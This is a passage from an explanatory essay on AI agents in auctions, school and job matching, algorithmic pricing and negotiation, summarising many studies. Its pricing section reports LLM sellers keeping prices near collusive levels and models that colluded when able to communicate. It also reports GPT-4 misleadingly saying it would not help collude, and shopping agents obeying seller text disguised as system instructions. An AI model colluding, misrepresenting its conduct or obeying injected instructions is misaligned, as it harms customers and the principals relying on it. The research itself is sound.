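| Consider the worst case for each possible bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| What do the others think you will bid? | 3.16 | 3.87 |
| What will the others bid? | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| You dislike risk | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The first two additions gave the models most or all of the argument for honest bidding. Asking the models about rivals usually made the results worse, probably because it prompted the kind of forecasting needed in a first-price auction. The statement that everyone is rational also concerns rivals, but it reduced the models' speculation about them.

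The evidence for individual hints is not strong. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty changes on only four models, and the two most helpful hints narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of changes tried.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to their bids. Bids improved after the second hint, although none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. With the worst-case prompt, the share of plans that discussed the worst case rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids barely changed. A developer who chose between these prompts by reading the explanations would probably have picked the less effective one.

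Describing a sealed auction as if it were a clock auction had mixed effects. Shah and colleagues told the models to treat their bid as the price at which they would drop out. GPT-4o's scaled deviation fell from 11.8% to 6.2%. Claude's fell only from 8.1% to 7.1%, and the share of its bids within 2% of the true value dropped from 28% to 7%. Gemini's deviation rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. The researchers note that Gemini was already the most accurate of the three and had little room to improve. That would explain an unchanged error better than one that nearly doubled.

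### Stronger models and a reworded rule

Better models make far smaller mistakes in second-price auctions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compares two of Meta's open models in such an auction, where bidding one's true value was a dominant strategy. The small Llama 3.1 8B bid exactly its value in 1 of 30 trials, and the larger Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30. Even so, the item went to the right bidder every time with both models. An earlier run had wrongly suggested that Llama 4 Scout was misreporting its value, because the researchers' program read the first number in each reply instead of the last. Some apparent irrationality in AI agents may come from similar faults in the surrounding software.

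Zhu and colleagues also tested four more capable models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of them. All four belong to an earlier generation than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Foster tested in Ann and Bob's game. Under the ordinary second-price rules, the four models' bids were off by an average of 3 cents, compared with about $3 for the older models. In many of their plans, they proved that honest bidding is a dominant strategy. They did not need the hints that had helped the older models.

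One change of wording undid this for Claude Sonnet 5. The ordinary rules said that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The new, equivalent version said that the highest bid by anyone else is your "price to win", and that you get the item at that price if you bid more. This is a menu description, which economists devised to help people see why honesty is safe, and it resembles the instructions suggested earlier for human bidders.

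With the new wording, Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Sonnet 5's plans show that it derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, in which each of n bidders offers (n − 1)/n of their value, and bid two thirds of its own. Bidding a third below values that average $24.50 gives an average error of about $8.20, close to the observed $8.70, so Sonnet 5 must have made this mistake in nearly every bid.

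In a second-price auction, an agent might bid only two thirds of its value against two rivals who bid their full values. If the rivals' values are equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the agent loses about 26% of its expected profit, because it misses many auctions it could have won profitably. If all three bidders make the same mistake, the one that values the item most still wins, but the seller receives a third less. This shared mistake is realistic if many people delegate their bidding to the same model.

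Sonnet 5 seems to have failed because it relied on the phrase "second-highest bid" to recognise which textbook problem it was facing, and without the phrase it chose the wrong one. Limited computation is a less likely explanation, since the model carried out a harder calculation than the auction required. The failure also doesn't look like noise around a correct bid, which averaging several drafts could reduce. People don't seem to rely on the wording in this way. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which the menu description had no reliable effect on human bids.

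Sonnet 5's bids looked perfect until the wording changed, so a seller or developer who tested it only on the standard description would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The average error was 3 cents, and GPT-5's bids stayed exact under both descriptions. Someone who expects capable agents to behave as maximisers could cite these results and argue that further training will close Sonnet 5's gap, although Sonnet 5 is the newer of the two models.

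The prompt's wording also affected Sonnet 5 in the clock auction. Its average error was $0.49 when the prompt described the bidders' values as independent and $2.12 when it described them as related, although the best strategy is the same in both cases.

In all of these tests, the agent was told exactly what the item was worth to it, so they can't show whether a valuation it formed itself would stay the same if the item's description were reworded.

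### Auctions without a dominant strategy

GPT-5-mini's accuracy did not extend to auctions in which the item is worth the same unknown amount to every bidder. In Shah and colleagues' version, the true value lay between 20 and 29, and each bidder saw a signal that could be up to 20 too high or too low. A bidder who knows this and sees a signal of 45 can work out that the item is worth between 25 and 29, but must also allow for the winner's curse.

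In the common-value auctions, GPT-5-mini's scaled deviation was 30% in the first-price version and 15% in the second-price version, compared with 48% and 18% for people. The size of its advantage is uncertain because there were only 30 bids in each version and the human benchmark was rough. All five models did worse in the first-price version, as people do. The common-value figures use a benchmark based on profits, so their exact size can't be compared with the private-value results. Still, GPT-5-mini made substantial errors in the common-value auctions after bidding almost perfectly in the private-value ones, though textbooks cover both. This supports the argument that agents fall short when a problem requires more calculation, but results from one 2025 reasoning model aren't enough to tell how long the shortfall will last.

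Some platforms do part of the bidder's calculation by estimating the chance of winning at each possible bid, and leave the choice of bid to the advertiser or seller. Suppose an item is worth 100 to you, you pay your own bid if you win, and the platform gives you this table.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if you win | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| 70 | 60% | 30 | 18 |
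| 80 | 70% | 20 | 14 |

The best bid is 70. The second column contains all the beliefs about rivals needed to work this out, so a simple calculator always gets the answer right. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) reports that small reasoning models often got it wrong. They sometimes chose another option even when the values they had written down ranked the best one first, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose the highest bid. With prices taken from eBay and reasoning fixed at 768 tokens (a few hundred words), wrong answers cost the models 7% to 17% of the profit a calculator would have made. Choosing the highest bid accounted for more than half of the loss for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

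More computation would help a model that can't finish calculating its best bid, but not necessarily one that finishes the calculation and then bids something else. The model's owner can avoid both problems by letting it call a calculator. But real bidding often involves budgets, several items and changing competition, and someone must first express these as numbers.

### Applying for jobs and schools

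When honesty is the best strategy in a matching procedure, an agent can score well without understanding the procedure. If its prompt contains its owner's true ranking, it only has to copy that ranking. A good test therefore also needs procedures in which honesty isn't the best strategy.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) included both. The study used a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the December 2025 model GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. Five agents applied for five places as job seekers, students or parents choosing a nursery. Every agent saw everybody's preferences and priorities, which made a profitable lie as easy as possible to plan. The researchers ran each combination of procedure, setting, model and preferences 100 times.

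One of the procedures was the Boston mechanism, in which acceptances are final from the first round. Under it, Ana from the earlier school example would do better by listing South first than by ranking the schools honestly, so an ideal maximiser in her position would lie.

The researchers also tested efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which Onur Kesten devised in 2010. It identifies applicants who push someone else out of a place and then lose it themselves, as Farah would have done by applying to Lake. The procedure cancels these claims and runs deferred acceptance again. Applicants can sometimes benefit from lying, but it is hard to tell when. In random serial dictatorship, a computer takes applicants in random order and fills places from their submitted lists.

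| Procedure | Is honesty always best? | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% (Gemini) | 56–96% |
| Boston mechanism | No | By far the fewest | – |

The rates for the two forms of deferred acceptance are the most comparable with human rates, because the researchers reused the instructions and two of the preference lists from an experiment with people. But human honesty varies greatly with the design of the experiment. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) reports rates from 16% to above 90% for ordinary deferred acceptance.

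Under the Boston mechanism, the models often lied, and the lies often got them a place they preferred, so they weren't simply copying their lists. Utility maximisation predicts this combination of successful lying under the Boston mechanism and honesty under deferred acceptance. People in the comparison experiment were more honest in the efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance, where lying can help, than in the ordinary version, where it can't, which is the opposite of what utility maximisation predicts. The AI agents were more honest in the ordinary version, but when they lied in the efficiency-adjusted version they often ended up worse off.

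Top trading cycles fits the prediction less well. Honesty is a dominant strategy under top trading cycles, yet Gemini misreported more often there than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, where honesty isn't dominant. GPT-5.2 misreported less often under top trading cycles. Obvious strategy-proofness can't explain why Gemini was more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance than under top trading cycles, since neither procedure has an obviously strategy-proof form in general. The cycles may have been harder to follow. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood complicated rules or reasoned too cleverly about them.

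Misreporting under strategy-proof rules also depended on the scenario. GPT-5.2 was less honest when applying for jobs than when applying to schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time in every setting, with the lowest rate in the job market. Misreports did more harm under top trading cycles, where fewer than half of the matchings in some job-market settings were efficient for the applicants.

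The rules of deferred acceptance still helped. When agents instead negotiated in conversation with randomly assigned partners, no setting produced stable matchings more than 60% of the time. Letting applicants choose whom to approach worked better, and occasionally as well as deferred acceptance, but it was far less reliable.

Older models make more mistakes under deferred acceptance, and short explanations help here too. Zhu and colleagues found that the models ranked an average of 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so this is about one wrong pair in every four lists. The rate fell to 0.2% when the models were told "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and that a ranking sets only the order of applications. Asking the models to think one rejection ahead raised the rate to 7.8%, and asking what the other students believed about them raised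 it to 9.1%.

The researchers also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, which is possible for the school priorities they used. They asked one student at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made no mistakes, and Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got 16 of 194 wrong, including 13 in which it turned down its own favourite. These rates can't be compared directly with the errors in full rankings, but they show that a model can get even a yes-or-no question with an obvious answer wrong.

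Hoshino and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes named a procedure or its dominant strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. They suggest that organisers publish clear explanations of their rules, so that future models can draw on them. This should help when honesty is an agent's best strategy, but otherwise the explanations would also teach agents how to exploit the rules.

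## Agents that learn from experience or act for someone else

An agent can bid in an auction without understanding it, by trying different bids and shifting towards the ones that have paid best. Many agents also act for a principal, the person or company whose utility matters, but the mechanism receives only what the agent reports. Learning by trial and error or acting for a principal can make predictions about a mechanism fail, even when every agent is good at its job.

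### Learning without regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret:

regret = total payoff of the best fixed action − total payoff the agent received

An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best fixed action in every round while the others did exactly what they did. Suppose an agent made 300 over 100 auctions, but would have made 340 by always bidding 6, the best fixed bid. Its regret is 40, or 0.4 per auction. A no-regret algorithm brings average regret per round towards zero over time, whatever the other players do.

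Multiplicative weights is a common algorithm of this type. It gives every possible bid a weight and chooses each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it increases the weights of bids that would have done well. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) cites data from advertising auctions in which bids largely fitted no-regret learning.

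No-regret learners' combined play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which nobody would gain by switching to one fixed action for every round. Many patterns meet this condition, and the learners don't always reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 100, and a coin toss settles ties. In a Nash equilibrium, both bid about 100 and earn almost nothing. If they instead always bid the same amount, which is equally often 0, 46, 64 or 73, each earns 27.1 per auction on average. The table shows what one of them could earn by switching to a fixed bid just above one of these amounts.

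| Fixed bid | Auctions won | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24.75 |
| 47 | 50% | 26.50 |
| 65 | 75% | 26.25 |
| 74 | 100% | 26.00 |

None of these beats 27.1, so neither bidder has any regret, yet the seller receives only about 46 on average instead of 100.

A more sophisticated learner would detect that its rival bids 0 whenever it bids 0 itself, and would bid 1 in those auctions instead. Algorithms that also eliminate this kind of regret lead to correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by replacing one action with another every time they use it. In a first-price auction, the bidder with the higher value then wins and pays about the other bidder's value. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that a large class of ordinary no-regret algorithms, which rarely choose actions that have done badly so far, can also settle only on this outcome. The bidding pattern in the example would arise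 only between algorithms designed to follow it.

### Misleading your own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that two multiplicative-weights agents don't learn to bid honestly in a second-price auction, even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy. Suppose an item is worth 10 to one user and 5 to the other, and their agents bid for such items repeatedly. The first agent wins with any bid above 5 and pays the same price each time, so experience gives it no reason to prefer 10 to 6. Since the second agent loses with any bid up to 5, it has no reason to bid 5 rather than 1. In a simulation with values in this proportion, the winner paid about 2.70 on average, instead of the 5 it would pay if both agents bid honestly. Learning thus led the agents to the kind of low-revenue equilibrium that Velez and Brown worried about.

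The low price gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose you value the item at 4 and your rival values it at 5. If you tell your agent the truth, it will always lose. If you say the item is worth 10, your agent will bid above 5, your rival's agent will lose every time and drift towards lower bids, and you will win at an average price of 2.70. You gain 1.30 per auction, and the item goes to the person who values it less. In a single auction, exaggerating could only have made you overpay, but over many auctions it changes what your rival's agent learns.

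Kolumbus and Nisan call this contest between users a meta-game. The users choose what to tell their agents, and the agents then bid in the auction. Whether a user benefits from telling their agent the truth depends on the type of auction.

| Auction | Is it best to tell your own agent the truth? |
|---|---|
| Second-price, one item | No |
| Generalised second-price, several advertising slots | No |
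| First-price, one item | Yes |
| Generalised first-price, two advertising slots | No |

The first-price auction is safe from misreporting because the learning agents' bids lead the winner to pay roughly the second-highest value, so users are in effect reporting to a second-price auction. In the two-slot auction, the seller gets 31% of the total value if both users are honest with their agents, but 11% if both mislead them as profitably as they can.

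These results assume that each user's value stays the same from one auction to the next. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses for sellers when many advertisers with varying values take part. The results also depend on the learning algorithm, since earlier researchers had shown that agents do learn to bid honestly in second-price auctions if they all start with a long enough period of random bidding. But *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the seller's revenue may fall to zero if bidders can also pay each other outside the auction.

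Users can also gain by misleading their agents in settings other than auctions. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. Suppose the market price is 120 minus total output, and each unit really costs 60 to make.

| Cost that the firms tell their agents | Output | Price | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
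| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its agent overproduce, which leads the other firm's agent to cut back. If both firms do this, they reach the equilibrium in the last row. Both are then worse off than if they had been honest, but their customers pay less. The firms lie only to their own software, which works as intended, whereas a family that games the Boston mechanism lies to the organisers.

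### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. Competition authorities mostly pursue explicit agreements, so they would struggle to deal with software that learned to collude unaided. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs can learn to collude.

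They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of numbers. Each number, Q(s, a), estimates the total profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing well afterwards, with later profits counting for less. In this experiment, the situation is the prices that all the sellers charged recently. After each round, the program updates the number it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

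Here α sets how much each new result changes the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Suppose the old estimate is 100, α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the round's profit is 8 and the highest estimate in the next situation is 110. The new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 110) = 101.25. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a price at random to test it.

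Because the situation includes recent prices, the program can learn to respond differently to a rival that has cut its price and one that hasn't. Suppose two sellers each make 10 per round at a high price, and the first then undercuts the second and makes 14. If the second has learned to respond by cutting its own price, the first might make only 5, 7 and 9 in the next three rounds before prices recover. Compared with keeping its price high, it has gained 4 and then lost 9. Over many such episodes, the later losses lower the number for undercutting through the δ term, and the program learns to leave its price high.

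Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of their market. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge, but well above the equilibrium price for a single round. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had programmed them to do this, and they couldn't communicate. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but remained substantial with three or four.

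High prices alone don't prove collusion. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms held back output, which raises prices, and that they held back even more when they had no memory of past actions. Firms without memory can't punish rivals for what they did earlier, so these had probably failed to learn the best strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked the strategies as well as the prices, and found that the programs were responding to each other optimally or nearly so. This matters because a firm would soon replace software that was losing it money.

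The main objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. At one price change an hour, 200,000 rounds would take about 23 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the Q-learning experiments, adds that the competing firms must all start using the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings. They must also keep using it, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed it. The critique argues that so much coordination suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

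Evidence from real markets gives some support to the worry that pricing software can collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Collusion explains that pattern better than cost savings do, but the pattern doesn't show how the software worked. The paper also cites evidence that the outcome depends on an algorithm's design, particularly on whether it learns from what it would have earned at other prices.

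### Language models as sellers

A language model has learned from its training text before it sets any prices, so the objection about training time doesn't apply to it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw its costs, its own recent sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or say that its rival was software.

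Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the profit-focused one, under which total profits came close to a monopolist's.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers tested whether such remarks affected prices by returning to earlier points in the experiment and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 0.04 on average, in a market where each unit cost 1 and the competitive price was 1.47. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

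Yet the agents' retaliation was mild. When a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit-focused instructions cut its own by only about 1 cent in the next round. If both prices are 1.80, the experiment's demand formula implies that a one-off cut of 1 cent earns a seller an extra 0.36, and that average retaliation reduces that gain by only about 0.11. Undercutting would therefore probably have been profitable, and the agents seem to have kept prices high partly because they overestimated the risk. When agents with different instructions competed, the one whose instructions mentioned the benefits of lower prices charged less and earned more. However, the agents may have reacted more harshly to large cuts than the averages suggest.

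GPT-4 is now very old, so in February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, using a high level of reasoning.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-5.2, average | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The newer model still charged well above the competitive price, but its profits were less than halfway to the monopoly level.

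Small changes to the instructions had surprising effects. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that early profits were better than late ones, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, although sellers who care less about the future should be more willing to undercut, because the punishment comes later. The agents also mentioned price wars more often in their plans. In repeated first-price auctions between two bidders with the same value, agents told that lower bids bring higher profits each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often.

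The experiments used a simple market with two sellers and a fixed number of rounds, and people find collusion harder to sustain as the number of sellers grows. The experiments may also understate the problem, because the agents couldn't talk to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which models that could communicate did so to collude. Asking a model about its intentions offers little protection. GPT-4 told the researchers that it wouldn't help a seller collude, which might have misled a well-meaning merchant.

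### Agents that shop and negotiate

Buyers can delegate to agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with live music. The customer gained the order's value minus its price if the order met every requirement, and otherwise paid the price and gained nothing.

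When the system showed the shopping agents the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved almost the highest possible total gain for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An ideal maximiser would never lose from having more options, since it could ignore the extra ones.

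The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received. They chose it from among three offers between 60% and 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues call this satisficing. In the earlier example of a seller who paid to see each offer, taking the first good one was the best strategy. But waiting didn't reduce these customers' utility, so their agents gave up a chance of a better deal and gained nothing in return. If real agents did this, businesses would gain more by replying quickly than by improving their prices or food.

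Some sellers also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest seller when given the disguised instructions.

Newer research suggests that order still matters. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats the first-offer habit as something a model must overcome before anyone can infer its preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much more a seller can charge when a marketing message makes its product more attractive to AI shoppers. It finds that they strongly favour options that come early.

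Training can stop an agent from committing too early to the highest opening bidder. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a selling agent with three buyers, who opened with offers between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who had offered $10.50 and ignored the others, one of whom could have paid up to $40.11. After reinforcement learning, it quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three before deciding whom to pursue.

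Opening prices can influence a negotiation even with only one buyer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini agents generally agreed on a higher price for a camera when the seller opened at $550 than at $520. The price was lower when the buyer made the first offer.

Agents can also miss deals that would benefit both sides. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One valued each unit of the first good at 2 and each unit of the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good is worth 400, while splitting both goods evenly is worth 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the agents talked without a set format, their deals averaged 75% with Llama 3.1 8B and 76% with Llama 4 Scout, about the same as even splits. With a fixed format for offers and replies, every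 negotiation ended in a deal, and Scout's average rose to 84%, but Llama 3.1's barely changed. These are small and fairly old models, so stronger ones may do better.

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then haggled on their behalf for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the real goods.

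Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, large differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people rated their deals as equally fair with either model. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those sellers had set.

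The interviews took less than ten minutes, so the agents knew little about their principals. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Which failures would better agents fix?

Some of these failures occurred because the agents weren't rational enough, meaning that they could have done better by their own objectives, given how everyone else behaved. This was true of the shopping agents that took the first offer and the negotiators that split both goods evenly. More capable models or better training should help, as training did for the agent with three buyers.

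The agent that bought the snowboard may have pursued its objective well. It needed more information about its principal, since a better negotiator would only have bought the unwanted snowboard more cheaply. The users who exaggerate their values in second-price auctions deliberately give their agents a wrong objective because they gain from it. The harm falls on rivals and sellers, so those users have no reason to correct the objective.

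The Q-learning sellers served their owners well, and each responded almost optimally to the other. The competitive price is the equilibrium of a single round, but repeated games can also have collusive equilibria, and the market's rules didn't exclude them. A second-price auction also has equilibria other than honest bidding. Making the agents more rational won't necessarily protect customers or auctioneers from these outcomes, but changing the rules might. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example with values of 10 and 5, the same learning agents would pay the seller about 5 in a first-price auction, compared with 2.70 in a second-price auction.

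The language models that set prices don't fit neatly into one group. The market's rules allowed high prices, but the GPT-4 agents also seem to have passed up profitable price cuts. A more rational agent might undercut its rival more often, which would help customers. Or it might learn to punish price cuts so severely that undercutting is no longer profitable.
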